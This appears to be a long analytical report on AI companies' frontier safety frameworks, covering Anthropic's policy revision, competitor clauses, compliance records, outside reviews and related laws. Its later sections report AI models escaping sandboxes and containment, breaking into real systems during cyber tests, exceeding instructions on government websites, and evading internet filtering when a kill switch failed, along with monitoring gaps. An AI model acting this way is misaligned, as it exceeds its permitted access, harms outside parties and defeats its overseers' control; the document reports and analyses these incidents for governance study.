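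A model now meets the threshold for automated research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic kept all its existing protections. The weakened commitments are therefore about what it would do with more dangerous models in the future, and the strengthened ones are mostly about what it will publish.

Anthropic's voluntary policy doesn't cover cyberattacks, but the company still covers them, along with manipulation, in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote to meet its legal obligations. This is some evidence that legislation can preserve minimum commitments while a company loosens its voluntary ones.

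The new policy removed the promise that Anthropic's critics value most, and one grader said that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel raised Anthropic's average grade for its framework from C+ to B−, crediting its detailed thresholds, its outside reviews and the officer responsible for the policy.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says its original policy rested partly on two hopes that didn't work out. It expected that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would produce evidence that other companies and governments would act on. It also expected governments to help with the most demanding safeguards by the time they became necessary.

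The thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

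Governments also acted slowly, and American politics shifted toward competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the higher levels might have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

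According to GovAI's summary of the new policy, Anthropic worries that if it slowed down to add safeguards and its competitors didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws, and not because today's models are very dangerous or because regulation had recently become less likely. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years a model would cross thresholds generally understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build this protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

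He thinks a pause of this kind would probably backfire. Companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity, and Anthropic would have no convincing evidence of danger to show the public. Anthropic would "look deluded and over-alarmist", and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that a company can propose a halt more credibly when it is winning, as the stronger player in a game can when offering a draw.

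Karnofsky thinks the old requirements were already harming Anthropic's work. Staff preparing for the higher levels could gamble on long shots, or make small improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He prefers targets that are ambitious but achievable, and gives the example of a runner who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

The policy already contained an escape clause, so Anthropic could have kept the promise until it became impossible to keep. Karnofsky argues against this because employees would have had two conflicting sets of goals, and because invoking the clause at the last moment would have taught other companies that they can scrap a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. He doesn't rule out a future unilateral pause, but says he can't specify the right conditions well enough to promise one.

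The argument about feasibility is the strongest of these. If nobody knows how to protect model weights from the most capable states, a company that promises to do so soon is in effect promising to pause, even if it didn't mean to. The argument that competitors would exploit a pause is harder to check, because it depends on Karnofsky's judgement of companies that he declines to name.

### The charge of moving the goalposts

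Reviewers for the AI Safety Index described the weakening of pause commitments as "moving the goalposts", in Axios' wording. Zvi similarly writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revised policy abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

GovAI found an escape clause in a footnote of Anthropic's old policy, so the promise to pause had always been conditional. But few people seem to have understood it that way. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Others say that people relied on the promise when choosing where to work. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding, though he says he has seen few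 specific examples of who promised what to whom.

Another commenter argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky replies in his post that changing the policy was far from easy and took a year of hard work. Both are partly right, because the policy made retreat slow and embarrassing but couldn't prevent it, and Anthropic's leadership made the final decision. Commenters also object that people are overlooking how much Anthropic's leaders stand to gain financially from the company's success.

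GovAI's researchers at first disliked Anthropic's revision but later came to favor it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If the company had left the promise in place and used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it won't honor. But they also note that a broken promise would have attracted much more scrutiny than a Risk Report concluding that the danger is unacceptable and that the company will proceed anyway.

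Their larger fear is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to loosen their own frameworks. Many modeled those frameworks on Anthropic's, so they could copy its looser commitments without its Risk Reports and roadmap. The timing is only weak evidence of this. The current frameworks of Meta and Google DeepMind both appeared within two months of Anthropic's revision, but OpenAI had loosened its framework ten months before Anthropic did, Google DeepMind may have weakened its commitment in an earlier version, and all of these companies faced new legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

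Karnofsky doubts that much was lost when companies deleted their pause commitments. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, so he sees little harm in companies admitting it. If he is right, the deletions made nobody less safe, but if the commitments had some chance of working, deleting them removed some protection. Nobody can settle this from the frameworks, because no company kept its original commitment long enough to have to decide whether to pause.

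### How competitor-relative clauses can lower standards

Suppose that company A's safeguards score 80 and company B's score 60, and that each company's framework lets it lower its safeguards to the other's level. The lowest standard that the framework allows is then:

permitted standard = the lower of the company's own standard and its competitor's

A can drop to 60, which is B's level. B's clause doesn't let it go any lower, because A was stricter. In a larger group, every company can fall to the level of the least strict one.

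If B later cuts its safeguards to 40 for commercial reasons, A can follow it down. If B then returns to 60, the clause doesn't require A to go back up, so it works as a downward ratchet. The opposite clause would require each company to match the other's better safeguards, so companies starting at 80 and 60 would both end up at 80.

No real clause is quite this permissive. The main versions differ in what triggers them and in what the company must do in return:

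| Clause | When the company may relax its safeguards or proceed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggested wording, 2023 | Other developers' progress poses unacceptable risks, and every other way of preventing them has failed | Tell staff, the board and the authorities that development is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, first version | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | AI must itself be useful for defense |
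| Anthropic, second version | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Make a serious case to the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Other companies' released models already create a risk | Don't increase the overall risk of severe harm; acknowledge the change publicly; stay more protective than the others and justify this claim |
| Anthropic, version 3 | A comparison with competitors helps to justify going ahead | Explain the comparison in a Risk Report; if it plays a major role, get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company |

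The clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy came closest to the simple case, because a competitor's weaker safeguards were enough to trigger it. It applied even if the competitor was only about to pass a threshold. Two companies with such a clause could each relax their safeguards because of a forecast about the other, and both forecasts could be wrong. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to use the clause.

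OpenAI's conditions are stricter. In the example, OpenAI would have to stay more protective than B, so it could drop from 80 to 61 but not to 60, and it would have to go back up if B improved. The condition on overall risk could forbid even the initial drop, because a second poorly protected model often adds to the danger. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it can't easily see how well a competitor's safeguards work.

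Version 3 of Anthropic's policy changes the starting point. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did less. It now begins with a lower level and will add the stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. With a competitor at 60, the result may be the same:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitor | Old approach | New approach |
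|---|---|---|
| The competitor is at 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The competitor is at 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The competitor's level is unknown | 80 | 60 |

The numbers are invented and leave out the case in which Anthropic has a clear lead. The last row matters most, because Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how well competitors are protecting their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are. Uncertainty now favors the looser standard, whereas under the old approach it favored the stricter one.

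If two companies both take the new approach, each can wait at 60 for the other to move, even if both would rather be at 80. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards could break this deadlock, but only if a competitor moves first and Anthropic has strong evidence of this. Karnofsky says the parts of the policy about competitors are meant to signal Anthropic's intentions, not to solve the coordination problem. He thinks they could still help prevent a race to the bottom if every relevant company behaved the same way.

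### Why calls for a slowdown depend on others

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers are heavily conditional. No company has committed to pausing first, and the offers would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify.

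The reasoning resembles Anthropic's case for dropping its own pause. Suppose a company values a joint pause at 5 units, because everybody becomes safer, but would lose 10 by pausing alone. If *p* is the chance that the others also pause, pausing is worthwhile only if:

5*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0

This requires *p*, the chance that the others stop too, to be more than two-thirds. Karnofsky thinks the real chance is very low, since some competitors would welcome the chance to get ahead. A conditional offer removes the risk of stopping alone, because the company stops only once it knows that the others have stopped.

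The index reviewers reject this reasoning and want each company to treat its pause commitment as a red line whatever its competitors do. They worry that if every company waits for the others, the conditions will never be met. This is a fair criticism of the offers made in June, which did little to bring those conditions about. The offers didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

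## Whether AI companies do what their frameworks say

Few researchers have checked AI companies' conduct against their promises, and the broadest study covers promises older than most of the frameworks. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what each model can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them.

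The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Some promises did much better than others:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and audio so that people can identify them | 92% on average |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average |
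| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 companies |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 of 16 companies |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 companies |

The 92% is inflated by the many companies that passed only because they don't make images or audio. The eight companies that do averaged 84%.

The low scores are harder to interpret. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and they ignored leaks and press reports. Roughly:

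score = share of promises kept × share of those that the company documents

A company that keeps 90% of its promises and documents 60% of those scores 54%, the same as one that keeps 60% and documents 90% of those. The average score of 53% therefore doesn't measure how often companies kept their promises. The problem is worst for model weights, because a company has good reason not to describe its defenses in detail. Eleven companies earned none of the three points for protecting weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two, so companies can evidently disclose something.

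Other scores are probably too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but these reports also advertise the models. Readers can't tell from the scores which of these things companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report explaining what they did to meet it.

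The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. This resembles the finding that late adopters of executive incentive plans were less likely to use them as intended. But the second group included companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, whose main business isn't building frontier models, so some of the promises didn't fit them well. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest. Contact between them may have spread good practice, but they are also among the largest companies and have more staff to document what they do.

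### Late frameworks and disputed promises

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish a framework. This only required writing a document, but just 12 of the 20 had done so by December 2025. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI met the deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late. Two other signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026.

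It is harder to check whether companies follow their published frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, has documented several apparent violations, the clearest by xAI. One week after publishing its 50% limit on lying, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on the test used for that limit. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

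In other cases, whether a company kept to its framework depends on how one reads the text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. No independent body can settle such a dispute before the company releases the model.

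Google promises new tests whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. If so, people used the new model for a week before Google published any test results for it.

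Cases like these can't show how often companies break their promises. Suppose one company makes 40 checkable promises, another makes four, and each breaks two. Both have two violations, but the first is far more reliable because it broke only 5% of its promises, while the second broke half. The Midas Project could document xAI's breach easily because xAI had committed to a number.

According to the Midas Project, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework defines levels of risk but doesn't attach binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the framework, but would learn little about how safe its models are.

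### Testing and whistleblowing in the AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found no published results from tests of whether the flagship models of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta ran their final tests on the version they released. Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final tests, but it described the changes.

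The reviewers' finding that no company had run a human uplift trial on the graded model may be wrong. The institute's evidence for Google DeepMind includes preliminary results from a laboratory trial by an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories. But some of that evidence comes from a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the trial may not have tested the graded one. Such trials are slow, as Anthropic found, so a company can sincerely promise one and still have no results for the model people are using.

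OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use". The order matters because a model can do damage before its release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model built for long tasks, then paused that access after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. But OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. The others may do no better, and marking OpenAI down for its answer gives them a reason not to disclose theirs.

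Written whistleblowing policies are a poor guide to how companies treat employees who speak up. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, while Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed only some details of theirs. The reviewers credited all four with offering several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones. But even the best policies scored at or near zero on some aspects of handling a report, such as standards for investigating it.

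At four companies, the reviewers found that the record didn't match the policy:

- Meta actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a person from criticizing the company.
- Google DeepMind faced complaints of retaliation, as well as dissent over military contracts.
- OpenAI faced an allegation about the firing of an employee.
- Alibaba Cloud retaliated against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

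These cases vary in strength, since some are complaints or allegations rather than findings of fact. The Alibaba case had nothing to do with AI safety, though it may still discourage employees from reporting a dangerous model. The reviewers found no reported incidents at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, and disagreed about what this meant. Employees there may have had nothing to report or may have been afraid to speak.

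### What METR saw that the public did not

METR has compared some of Anthropic's public claims with private evidence, which gives an idea of how far public documents can mislead a grader. Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the internal version of that section.

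Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

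Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They saw the internal report but not the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

METR got much more access for a second review, published in November, of the risk that AI would automate AI research. It received the private report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low as of mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

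*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in the two versions. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement may well have been true, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2 or how unsure Anthropic was.

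Readers also have to take a good deal of METR's findings on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors speed up theirs. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions had affected its findings.

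In both reviews, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public evidence. Someone grading Anthropic from its public documents would therefore probably have rated its monitoring too highly and underestimated how close its models were to the threshold. But these are two reviews of one report by one company, and neither overturned the conclusion that the risk was low. At another company, the private evidence might be more reassuring than the public evidence.

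Sometimes even the company doesn't know what its practice is. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Nobody could have found this gap by reading Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another lapse, in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

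A review can also uncover problems that the reviewer never looks for. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a fourth incident. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

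METR's criticism also seems to have changed what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

A document can carry an outside evaluator's name even if nobody checked the company's compliance. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before Anthropic released it in September. METR wrote in its summary that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold, and that Anthropic had a chance to edit the text.

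The deepest reviews cover only Anthropic, so they can't show whether it keeps its promises better or worse than its competitors. A comparison using private evidence seems feasible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But that pilot assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies, not whether each company was following its framework.

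### When companies accepted a cost

The record also includes cases in which a company gave up time, customers or money for the sake of safety. They had different causes:

| Case | Cost to the company | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Filters block some harmless requests | Framework |
| Meta adds safeguards to Muse Spark, 2026 | Extra work before release | Framework |
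| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber abilities, September 2026 | Fewer customers get the full model | Framework |
| Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Delayed sales | Its own judgement |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, early 2026 | A lost contract | Its own limits on use |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5, June 2026 | Customers lose access within days of the release | Government order |
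| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, summer 2026 | Lost training time | Incident |
| OpenAI pauses training again, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Lost training time | Incident |
| OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Delayed sales | Its researchers' concerns |

Meta's case is useful because Meta isn't known for caution. It couldn't rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it concluded that the model met its "high risk" threshold. It then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released the model. This is how a framework should work, although Meta judged the risk itself, as OpenAI did with Astra.

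Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview even though its framework didn't require it to. The model had found thousands of unknown security flaws and could write programs to exploit them, for as little as $50 per run. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. Anthropic complied, but obeying a government order doesn't show whether it keeps voluntary promises.

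OpenAI's two pauses in training are the most striking cases, because critics doubted that any company would stop training. Both followed a failure. The first came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company is also shifting resources toward safety. Under a new procedure that OpenAI announced in August, automated monitors must raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Fortune, 2026). Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must stop the run immediately.

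A month later, another model escaped containment. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced its second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report links the pause to a separate event on 20 September, in which a research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet and OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training, and says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

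The second pause may also have been consistent with OpenAI's rules for models at its "Critical" level. But OpenAI paused because of the escape, not because a test result had crossed a threshold. Frameworks are supposed to trigger precautions before anything goes wrong. In these cases they led companies to add filters and restrict access, but OpenAI stopped training only after its containment had failed.

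The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to prevention. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers raised concerns before the release and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so political pressure may also have contributed.

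Companies and their critics draw opposite conclusions from this kind of record. In October 2026 Amodei listed steps that he said had cost Anthropic a lot commercially, including its biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, whose list included Anthropic's weaker pause commitment and a compliance framework with no binding rules on models used internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these steps were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice.

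Amodei acknowledges that some of the actions Calvin criticized were mistakes, and defends the looser policy as necessary for flexibility. Each man chose examples that supported his case, so neither list shows how reliably Anthropic keeps its promises.

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company will briefly stop training without waiting for its competitors. The second pause lasted eleven days. Karnofsky was worried about a pause that might last years, and no evidence so far shows whether any company would accept one.

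## Whether benchmarking or something else explains the similarity

Frontier safety frameworks have much in common, including their headings, the dangers they list and what they omit, but this doesn't mean the companies copied one another. Laws now require many of the same things, and some of the same experts have advised companies, graders and governments. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, coercion or shared professional ideas could explain the similarity as well as imitation could.

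### The order of publication

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Companies then published their main frameworks and revisions in this order:

| Date | Company document | What else might have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | METR's proposal |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Anthropic's example; the British government's request in October for companies' safety policies |
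| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | The AI Seoul Summit, days later |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's second version | No obvious outside event |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere publish frameworks; xAI publishes a draft | The Seoul deadline; the first AI Safety Index two months earlier |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second version | Drafting of the EU's code of practice |
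| August and September 2025 | xAI's full version; Google DeepMind's version 3.0 | EU rules in force from 2 August; California's SB 53 close to passing; new index grades in July |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 in force from 1 January 2026 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's third version | Anthropic's doubts about pausing alone |
| April 2026 | Meta's replacement framework; Google DeepMind's version 3.1 | Anthropic's revision; New York's final RAISE Act in March; EU enforcement due in August; index grades from December |

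Magic had also published by August 2024, and Naver and NVIDIA by December 2025.

Six companies published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, which is the clearest sign of outside pressure. If they had mainly been reacting to each other, they would probably have published at different times, as each read what the last had written. The deadline explains the timing but not the similar content, because the Seoul commitments left the details to the companies. When writing those details, companies could draw on the three earlier frameworks.

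Google DeepMind published its first framework just before the summit at which Google promised to publish one. A company that expects a requirement may act early, so an upcoming event can prompt a document that predates it.

### What the wording suggests

The wording of successive versions gives better evidence of borrowing. METR quotes the biological weapons thresholds in the earliest frameworks. Anthropic measured a model's added danger against "search engines and textbooks". Three months later, OpenAI gave "textbooks, search engines" as examples of existing resources. By spring 2025, Anthropic's threshold referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and OpenAI's to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI may have read Anthropic's policy, or both may have consulted the same biosecurity experts.

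The companies also dropped the same danger, autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and earns the money to keep running. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered it in 2024. By December 2025 METR no longer listed it as a separate category for any of the three, though all three covered automated AI research. No law had required this change. The companies may have followed each other, or researchers may have come to see automated research as the more urgent problem.

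Radiological and nuclear weapons are a more revealing case, because OpenAI's policy and the law treat them differently. OpenAI's first framework covered them, but its April 2025 revision covered only biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic made the same change to its voluntary policy in February 2026. California and the EU still include radiological and nuclear weapons, as does the separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic's voluntary policy thus moved closer to a competitor's and further from the legislation.

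### What the laws require of a framework

The EU's AI Act applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later.

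California's SB 53 requires a framework from developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the EU code with the two state laws, whose texts appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

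| Subject | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Set measurable tiers for each major risk, including one the model hasn't reached | Explain how the company sets and applies thresholds |
| Safeguards | State what each tier would require | Explain how test results lead to safeguards |
| Model weights | Name the attackers the company means to stop, and protect against them | Explain how the company protects unreleased weights |
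| Stopping | Proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable | Explain how the company reviews risks before release or extensive internal use |
| Timing of tests | Run light tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release | No set schedule |
| Outside checks | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Explain how the company uses third parties |
| Updates | Reassess the framework at least every 12 months and record changes | Review it yearly; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
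| Readers | The EU's AI Office gets the full text; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public gets the text, with redactions |

The state laws mostly require a company to describe its safety practices and then follow them. The EU code also specifies some of what those practices must include, such as a form of pause commitment, but the company still decides which risks are acceptable.

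### Laws that copied the companies

California's legislators openly built on what companies were already doing. In their findings, they described publishing frameworks as already "an industry best practice" among major developers, but complained that not all developers reported enough. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it likewise said the bill "would formalize practices" that many frontier companies already followed.

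The ten topics in California's law include five of the nine common elements that METR counted in twelve company frameworks: thresholds, deployment safeguards, security for model weights, accountability and updates. These five appeared in an average of 11.2 frameworks. The law leaves out the two conditions for halting, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, and the timing of tests, which appeared in an average of 8.25. So California adopted what nearly every company had already written and left out the elements that companies most often omitted. The EU code covers all nine.

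Lobbying helps to explain the pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state and international rules. It finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut models down completely. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to a later California bill, SB 53, in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement, along with a ban on deploying high-risk models.

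New York then copied California. Its legislature had passed a different bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. Both laws open by declaring that their state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research".

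New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It requires the framework to describe the company's approach "in detail" and companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new state office can write further rules and that penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

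Caroli and Mehta suggest that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because other states quickly moved toward it. Newsom had encouraged this by calling the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But Illinois has since approved a law that does require outside evaluation, so the lock-in isn't complete.

### Peers as the legal yardstick

Several legal provisions set standards for a company based on what other companies do. California and New York ask companies how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The EU code calls for a framework that is at least state of the art, meaning "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

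These standards could lead companies to adopt very different safety practices. In SaferAI's ratings, a company that combined the best existing provisions would score roughly three times as high as the middle company. A company aiming for consensus might reasonably stop near the middle, but one aiming for the state of the art would have to go much further. The EU standard could therefore require more of the other companies each time one improves, depending on how strictly the AI Office interprets "state of the art."

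The EU code can also work in the opposite direction, because it doesn't require a company to protect a model's weights if the model is "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. One developer can therefore remove a security requirement for many others by openly releasing a powerful model. This is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But a model that is weaker overall might still be better at, say, virology, and the quoted wording doesn't settle whether the exemption covers it.

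The code also lets a company do less outside testing if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model". A company can use a competitor's model as the reference only if the company has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's weights. This rules out most closed models from competitors, so companies will usually have to compare a new model with one of their own.

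The American definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that is already public, but only if the information is available "from a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't dismiss its model's advice on making a weapon with the common argument that a competitor's model gives the same advice.

### Frameworks rewritten to fit the law

Once the laws existed, companies began writing their safety frameworks to comply with them. The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

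Anthropic's compliance framework is the clearest example because the company wrote it to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it plans to comply, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks and loss of control, which California treats as catastrophic risks.

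When it published this document, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it removed the pause commitment from its voluntary policy, openly and at length. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it doesn't require a pause commitment. Anthropic also keeps the voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework, and says it will use separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from the policy.

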